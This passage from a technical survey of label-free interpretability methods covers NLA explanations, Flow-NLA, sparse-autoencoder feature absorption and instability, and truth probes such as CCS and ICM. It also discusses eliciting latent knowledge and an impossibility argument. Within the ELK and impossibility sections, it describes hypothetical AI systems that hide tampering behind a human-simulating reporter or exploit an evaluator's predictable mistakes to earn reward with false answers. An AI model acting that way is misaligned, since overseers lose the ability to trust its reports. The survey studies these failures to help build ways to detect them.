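Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, which weakens the test. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same language model were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the altered versions may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to do better with the original. This problem affects the geometric argument less, because that argument shows that changing any one word barely changes the reconstructor's output. The study also covers only one NLA, and its main result comes from 35 conversations.

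Denamganaï also checked whether the altered versions did badly only because an outside model had written them. Paraphrases by that model moved the reconstruction by a median of 2.1% of the distance to another activation's reconstruction, so a private vocabulary cannot explain much of the result. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2% of that distance, which could be due to a code based on word order or to the loss of the sentence's ordinary meaning.

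The paper suggests adding a comparison between true and false descriptions to the training loss. Someone would have to supply descriptions known to be true, which label-free training was meant to make unnecessary.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues looked for a richer training signal that would still need no labels. They start from a limitation of the squared error. Activations and reconstructions both have length 1, so the best possible average loss for a given explanation is

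$$2 - 2\,\|\mu\|$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all activations that the explanation could describe. Information that doesn't change this average earns no reward.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero, so the best possible loss without an explanation is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, so the loss is still 2.

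The *Flow-NLA* method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the explanation. In the same example, suppose the true activation is $(1, 0)$, which points right, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction turns it into $(0.55, 0.5)$. Without the explanation, right has a probability of 51% and up 44%, so the best estimate lies between them, with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and raises the probability of right to 96%, which reduces the squared error to 0.008. The explanation now earns a reward because it helps the reconstructor remove the noise.

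In practice, the reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

$$R = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(h_\lambda, \lambda, z)\|^2\, d\lambda$$

Here $z$ is the explanation, $h_\lambda$ is the noisy activation, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio. Very high and very low values of $\lambda$ contribute little, because the reconstructor doesn't need the explanation when the activation is almost clean and can predict only the average when the activation is pure noise.

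The table shows the share of claims that the text did not support or contradicted.

| Language model | Released NLA | New NLA, original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's explanations also had fewer writing defects. They were about as good as before for answering questions about the text, but worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, by four points for Apertus and two for Qwen.

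Flow-NLA mostly prevents false claims from increasing during training, but it does not remove those already present after the warm start, and most claims are still unsupported. The example with four directions does not explain why confabulation should fall. It concerns true information that the old loss failed to reward, but a false, related detail can also help with denoising. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording. They also caution that they cannot credit the improvement to the loss alone, because the runs differed in other ways.

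### Claims about the text and claims about the computation

The high confabulation rates are for claims that researchers can check against the text. Lek and colleagues' judge did not score predictions of future text or claims about the model's hidden computation, so their figure of more than 75% does not estimate how often NLAs are wrong about what a model is computing.

A claim about a model's internal state can be accurate even when the text doesn't support it. In the audit of Opus 4.6, nothing in the conversation established that the user was Russian, so a comparison with the text would count that claim as unsupported. But the faulty training data suggests that the model had come to treat the user as a Russian speaker.

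In another transcript from the same audit, by contrast, the NLA explanations appeared to be correct even though the visible text suggested a different one. The user asked the model to use a tool for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the tool, which was deliberately faulty, returned 492. The model answered 491. The NLA explanations indicated that it had calculated the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces influences inside the network supported this.

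Denamganaï also distinguishes what a single activation determines from what only the whole computation determines, such as a plan. One activation may not contain enough information to confirm a claim about a plan. The altered claims in the experiment tested only facts about the conversation, so NLAs might do better or worse on plans and intentions.

Checking claims about the computation requires an intervention, such as the rabbit and mouse edit. Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal link with behaviour, but argue that they do not establish what the internal state is. Opus 4.6 chose different numbers when researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation. The activation could have represented a belief about rewards, but the added vector might also have acted like a new instruction in the prompt.

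Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. They recommend using explanations to generate hypotheses and then checking those hypotheses by other means. Bazzani and Mossing found some support for this use. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an author's age group, native language or historical period from NLA explanations than from the author's own text.

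Results on the causes of behaviour are weaker. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations could reveal when a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B to give a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions.

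## Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct well and miss the features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), an older tool for reading a language model's activations, are meant to find the features that the model itself uses, such as "this word starts with S". Single neurons are a poor guide to these features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space and fits in more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly.

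An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of strengths $z_j$, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the matching directions $d_j$:

$$\hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j + b$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. Each strength and its direction make up a *latent*, which fires when its strength is above zero. An SAE often has 16 to 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Nobody has a list of the true features to compare with the $d_j$, so training minimises a proxy:

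$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| \,\right]$$

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two terms, the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the latents' activations. Some newer designs instead limit how many latents can fire. Researchers hope that an SAE can rebuild activations accurately from a few directions only if those directions are the true features.

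### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty can favour the wrong directions even when reconstruction is perfect. Take two perpendicular features of length 1: $f_1$ for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "the word *short*". The second never occurs without the first, so the activation for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. An SAE with two latents can represent it in two ways:

- One latent points along $f_1$ and the other along $f_2$. Both fire with a strength of 1, and the penalty is 2.
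- The second latent points along $f_1 + f_2$. This sum has a length of $\sqrt 2$, so the latent fires with a strength of 1.41 while the first stays silent. The penalty is 1.41.

Both versions reconstruct "short" exactly, and in both the first latent still fires for other words that start with S. The merged version therefore has the lower loss. The encoder can keep the first latent from firing for "short" by measuring $f_1 - f_2$ instead of $f_1$, which gives 0 for "short" and 1 for the other words. Partial merging also lowers the penalty, to about 1.62 if the second latent takes over half of $f_1$. Training can thus move from the separate version to the merged one with the loss falling throughout.

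In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this *feature absorption* and proved that it lowers the loss. Their proof allows the merged direction to have a length of 1.41, so it needs a strength of only 1, and the penalty falls from 2 to 1. Designers often fix the length of every direction at 1, because an SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by lengthening its directions and shrinking its strengths.

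They also simulated absorption with four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the SAE merged them as in the example. When the second sometimes occurred alone, absorption was only partial. An SAE that limits the number of active latents, without penalising how strongly they activate, also absorbed features, because merging two latents leaves room for another to be active. In absorption, the proxy objective therefore penalises the intended solution.

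Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a property they could check for every word, its first letter. They examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S and fired for most of them, but not for "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for "starts with S" as the main latent's direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" feature.

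Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less confident that the word starts with S. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction. The model was therefore using the starts-with-S feature absorbed into the "short" latent, which the latent that appeared to represent that feature had failed to capture.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in sparser ones. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs identified first letters as well as a linear probe. The absorption measure probably gives an underestimate, because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces it. First letters are a narrow test, but the same gap would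 matter more in a latent used to detect deception, because its exceptions would be hard to notice.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data.

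The comparison covered four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka arranges its latents in nested groups.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of BatchTopK's latents matched a true feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

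In a second version, some features were thousands of times as common as others, which is closer to real activations. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%.

The recovered features were almost all among the most common. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK therefore missed mainly features that occur in fewer than one activation in a thousand. This makes its 43% recovery rate less alarming, unless an auditor needs those rare features.

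Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK can use more latents on one input and fewer on another. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. TopK's limit also did not match the data exactly, because the number of features varied between activations.

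One objection to the experiment is that its features occur independently, while real features are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues reply that correlations should make recovery harder. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

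The artificial data also has only 100 dimensions, while Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304. The cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.02 in 2,304, so the artificial features interfere with one another more. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the task was solvable when all features were equally common, but not how hard it was compared with finding features in real activations.

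TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where versions with frozen random parts performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simplified setup. If they are right, the other three designs' failures may be partly an artefact too. The experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features, but the 7 to 9% figure is not an estimate for language models.

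### Baselines with frozen random parts

On real activations there is no list of true features, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these tests can tell a trained SAE from one that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. They trained three such baselines on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns which of them to use. This tests how far an SAE can get without learning any directions.
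- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can turn by at most 37 degrees from its random starting value (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This tests whether small adjustments are enough. The idea came from a training run in which an SAE explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of training, while most of its directions had barely moved.
- *Frozen encoder*: random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder. This tests whether the latents need to learn what to detect.

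The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on Gemma-2-2B. The probing tests train a classifier for a concept, such as a person's profession, on the one or five latents that best distinguish it. The editing test replaces some latents for one word with those for another. For example, the edit is meant to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there.

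| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the interpretability test, one language model described a latent from texts that made it fire, and another used the description to predict whether the latent would fire on new texts. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, similarly found that SAE latents from an untrained language model seemed about as interpretable as those from a trained one.

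A probing score can be high by chance, because the test uses the best of 73,728 latents and a few random latents are bound to correlate with any concept. Random directions can also reconstruct an activation fairly well when there are so many to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder mostly learns which directions to choose, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

The paper's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The frozen decoder came closest in probing and the soft-frozen decoder in interpretability and editing, so no single baseline came close on everything. With three training runs of each kind, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for editing.

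The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A decoder direction that turns 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to the direction's starting value. But reducing the limit on turning to 18 degrees lowered the one-latent probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so most of the performance did not depend on the freedom to turn further.

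Weak tests may explain much of the similarity. On Llama-3-8B, editing scores ranged only from 0.48 to 0.53, so that test could hardly have revealed a difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that two of its measures should not be used. Neither is in the table, but Chanin also found the remaining measures noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

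### Uses of learned features

Intervening on learned latents can sometimes affect a model as intended. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's first letter and turned on the latent for another letter. With the best SAEs, this often changed the letter the model gave, though it worked completely for some words and not at all for others.

The evidence on steering, which means changing a model's output by adjusting its activations, is disputed. According to the title of the AxBench paper (2025), "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply, which according to its title found that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". A latent that steers well is useful, but it may not fire every time its feature is present. The absorption results suggest that detection and steering need separate tests.

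### Features that recur across training runs

If an SAE finds the model's real features, a second SAE trained from different random values should find them too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most recurred in nearly all of them, but a smaller group recurred in almost none.

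This is some of the best evidence that training finds more than a convenient set of random directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions almost never have a similarity of 0.7. Even if soft-frozen latents from two runs both turned as far as possible towards the same feature, their similarity would typically be only about 0.36.

The recurring, or stable, latents also mattered more for reconstruction and for GPT-2's next-word predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because the unstable ones fire less often, and this still did much less harm than removing the stable ones. Automatic explanations of the unstable latents more often described surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words.

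However, the unstable latents together occupied a similar region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Each run divided that region along different directions. The loss may be equally low for each set of directions, just as two pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface equally well. A researcher who interprets one of these directions on its own may therefore be describing an arbitrary result of one training run.

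Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated whether more data makes the features more reproducible. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of a single latent in the largest run.

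| SAE for Gemma-2-2B | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (sparsity penalty) | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

With 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, and most other standard scores did not improve steadily with more data. Someone looking only at these scores would therefore have little reason to suspect that most of the latents were different. The percentages are not comparable with the 75% for GPT-2, because the matching rule is stricter and the runs used different amounts of data.

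Some of the agreement may also come from shared starting values. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random values.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the latents most likely to recur. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. But this method cannot remove absorption if every run learns it, and training favors absorption in every run because the merged solution has a lower loss.

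## Truth probes that find another consistent feature

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which is meant to recover all of a language model's features, a *truth probe* is a simple classifier for just one, whether the model represents a statement as true. Such a probe would be useful because a model can give a false answer, such as a common misconception from the human writing it was trained on, even when its activations contain the right information. People could train the probe on labelled statements, but they can't label statements whose truth they don't know. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the labels with properties that truth should have, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

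### Two reporters with the same loss

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the underlying problem with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, receives a camera feed and a plan and predicts what the camera will show. People then choose plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video may also look good if the plan tampers with the camera or replaces the diamond with a fake. A predictor that predicts such videos correctly must represent the tampering in some form.

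The designers add a second part, the *reporter*, to answer questions about what the predictor represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training the reporter to answer honestly. The obvious method is to train it on situations that people can judge with confidence, but two different reporters fit such data. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond still there?"

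| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, theft visible | No | No |
| Diamond gone, camera shows a false picture | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two situations, where the direct translator and the human simulator have identical loss. Adding the third would make things worse, because people would answer "yes" and the human simulator would then have lower loss. Christiano and colleagues think that training might well find the direct translator, since the predictor already represents what is going on, but they worry that nothing in the loss ensures it.

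### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid human answers altogether. Their method, which they introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$).
2. Run both texts through a language model and record an activation for each.
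3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts. This removes the most obvious difference between them, the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability $p$ that the text is true.

The loss for one question is

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term measures *consistency*, or how close the probabilities of a statement and its negation come to adding up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards *confidence* by penalizing the smaller of the two probabilities. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

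Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five language models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts mostly did not lower the other models' accuracy, so the evidence that CCS can find the truth when a model's answers are wrong came mainly from UnifiedQA.

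The loss also does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the correct answers and kept the better one, which is impossible when the answers are unknown. They describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and", but did not use it in the main evaluation.

### Zero loss for any property of the question

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let $h(q)$ be such a property, equal to 1 or 0, for example whether the question contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by

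$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The consistency term is then $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. One of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0, so the confidence term is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$. CCS classifies a question by the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which is $h(q)$. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss and classifies questions by their number of letters.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any trained probe can be turned into one that classifies by any other property, by replacing $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts wherever the original classification disagrees with that property. The new probe has the same loss, provided the confidence term is first corrected for a slight bias towards low probabilities.

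These proofs show that the loss can't single out truth, but they don't show that a linear probe can find every alternative. Suppose a network represented a question's number of letters and the final "Yes" or "No" as two separate parts of the activation. Step 3 would remove the part for the final word and leave the two texts with identical activations. The probe would then give both texts the same probability, so its loss could not fall below 0.2. To get a lower loss, a linear probe needs a feature that combines the final word with something earlier in the text and so changes sign between the two texts, such as whether the final word matches an opinion stated earlier. Which of the available features it finds depends on the network, the prompt and the training procedure.

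### Irrelevant words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues planted such features in prompts to find out what probes learn in practice. They tested CCS alongside two standard methods that ignore negation: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters. In the main experiments, they used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

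In the first experiment, the question was whether a film review was positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. All three methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by the irrelevant word, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

Real prompts are unlikely to end in "Banana", so the second experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, as either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice stated her view several times.

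In the third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. In the prompt's examples, she classified texts by topic correctly, except that she mislabeled texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means were still mostly right about companies, so this distraction, though more natural, was weaker.

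The probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the second experiment, a probe could instead check whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Either way, the probe failed to find the right answer.

CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. PCA uses the pairing of each statement with its negation, but no other relation between the two. The consistency term therefore seems to contribute little, and much of CCS's success probably comes from the pairs, in which truth is often the largest difference left after step 3.

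Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has few enough truth-like features for researchers to list them all and pick out the right one. They argue that a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each of those sets of beliefs would also be roughly consistent. Requiring more logical consistency would exclude "Banana" but not the beliefs of a well-informed character who is wrong about some things.

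Another response is to remove distracting features before training. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from the same diagnosis, that the most prominent feature left after step 3 may not be knowledge. The method sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts averages within each cluster. If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", this removes the effect of those words too. However, it can only remove features that the clustering picks up, and it could remove truth if the clusters happened to separate true statements from false ones.

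Researchers have continued to use CCS despite these problems. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied it to 16 language models, using pairs of harmful and safe statements. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores of models whose representations had separated the two kinds of statement well, which suggests that the probe had responded to the negation itself. The result does not show that the probe measured what the models represent as true, since a feature for social acceptability would respond to "not" in the same way.

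### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximisation* (ICM) looks for a set of answers instead of a direction in activation space. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It gives every example in a data set a label, such as "true" or "false", and scores the whole set $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

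Here $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $P$ is the probability that the language model gives this label after seeing all the other labelled examples, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. With 100 examples, the sum is about $-10.5$ if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, and about $-69.3$ if it gives each a probability of 0.5, which is chance level for two possible labels. Labels that follow one recognisable concept therefore score well.

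Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step. It starts by randomly labeling a few examples, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. If the score improves, the method keeps the new label. If the score falls, it may still keep the label, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

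Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, and the contradiction count is meant to prevent this. For maths problems, the rule was that two different answers to one question can't both be true. This rule still permits labelling every answer false, so the mixed starting labels and the search presumably help avoid that solution.

ICM did much better than CCS. On questions about common misconceptions and on checking maths solutions, it matched training on correct labels. In judging which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless, it beat training on labels from crowd workers. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results so close to those with real labels, so they repeated the procedure on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One of them also replicated it independently with different code.

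The researchers also tested ICM on a task where language models outperform people, identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. They then used preference labels from ICM to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about as well as a version trained with human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse ones on maths and coding. Another model's reward system produced these scores, so the result is less direct than the benchmark scores.

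Wen and colleagues then designed a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, but no method could learn such a preference without being told about it. The result shows that ICM finds a concept the model already connects with the question. The method works if that concept is the one the designers want, but they can't tell from the score whether it is, because labels that followed Alice's opinions would also be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions.

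### Three stress tests

Label-free methods may succeed on benchmarks partly because the benchmarks are easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that standard test sets are unusually easy because truth is their most prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. For each of these advantages, the researchers built data sets that lack it and ran experiments with them on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

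They tested CCS, PCA and *bootstrapped prompting*, in which the model labels examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt and labels the examples again. They did not test ICM, but cite earlier work in which bootstrapped prompting produced labels about as accurate as ICM's using much less compute. They also tested *easy-to-hard* training, which uses labels for a much simpler task, in this case judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

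**Prominent features other than truth.** The model had to choose the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. When the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than two when the tense was changed. The professor's answer is presumably the most prominent of these features to the model.

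Another test used political statements, with a prompt about either whether a statement was left-wing or whether it was factually correct. Almost all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning in both cases. This result is more worrying than the "Banana" one because political leaning was a natural part of the data.

Unequal numbers of true and false examples should matter because step 3 of CCS subtracts the average activation separately for texts ending in "True" and texts ending in "False". Suppose the final word adds $+w$ or $-w$ to an activation, and the truth of the whole text adds $+t$ or $-t$. A correct solution then gives $w + t$ when followed by "True" and $-w - t$ when followed by "False". An incorrect solution gives $w - t$ and $-w + t$. If correct and incorrect solutions are equally common, the averages are $w$ and $-w$, and subtracting them leaves $\pm t$. If all the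 solutions are correct, the averages are $w + t$ and $-w - t$, and subtracting them leaves nothing.

CCS and PCA did get much worse when all the solutions in the training set were correct. By the same argument, they should also have failed when all the solutions were incorrect, but they did at least as well as with balanced data, and Canavan and colleagues do not explain why.

In a more practical test, the models had to detect malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. The score was the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Only easy-to-hard training with the larger model scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87. The same method scored 0.67 with the smaller model.

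**Questions without an answer.** The last data set mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method should give the political claims scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where $G$ and $P$ are the scores for maths and politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. The result is 1 if all political claims get the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores look the same. None of the methods that worked without labels for the task itself reached 0.6, although some ranked the maths solutions well.

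Canavan and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence about political claims. That interpretation fits bootstrapped prompting, but the measure also falls when a method gives the two kinds of text different average scores. CCS did this, separating maths from politics instead of true from false. The researchers acknowledge that mixing such different texts is unrealistic and probably caused the separation.

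Two possible remedies helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably across them. The first combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would track truth, and weighted each by either its agreement with the others or its performance on the easy task. Combinations of PCA directions were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning when the model was prompted for correctness. The second remedy trained one probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Canavan and colleagues also tried the method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* on the problems with a professor's answer, but it did not appreciably improve on the original subtraction.

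The researchers made the tests easier for the probes by using correct answers to choose which side of each unsupervised probe meant "true", and by picking the network layer on which CCS had done best on the original maths problems. In real use, such as catching an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice, there would be no correct answers for making these choices or for revealing that the probe had failed.

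### An impossibility argument and its assumptions

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a preprint from June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues return to the problem of the two reporters. They model the AI system and its surroundings as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. An answer is *truthful* if it matches reality and *honest* if it is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world. They call the human simulator an *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator whose judgement it reproduces need not be a person.

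They first prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a system with enough capability and information. Two further theorems show how rewarding true answers can fail to produce honest ones.

An evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training can reward a system for giving false answers. Suppose a system must judge whether code is correct, and the engineer who grades it always overlooks one kind of bug. Calling code with this bug correct then earns the highest reward, so a system that always maximises its reward will give an answer that conflicts with its own model of the world. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system can't predict them.

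The second theorem assumes perfect grading during training. Its proof compares two goals, stating the truth and matching the evaluator:

1. On the training data, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
2. A system that pursues the second goal skilfully everywhere therefore gets full marks in training.
3. If the training procedure is *indifferent* between systems with full marks, it may produce this one.
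4. If the evaluator is wrong in some situation outside the training data, the system will repeat the mistake there.

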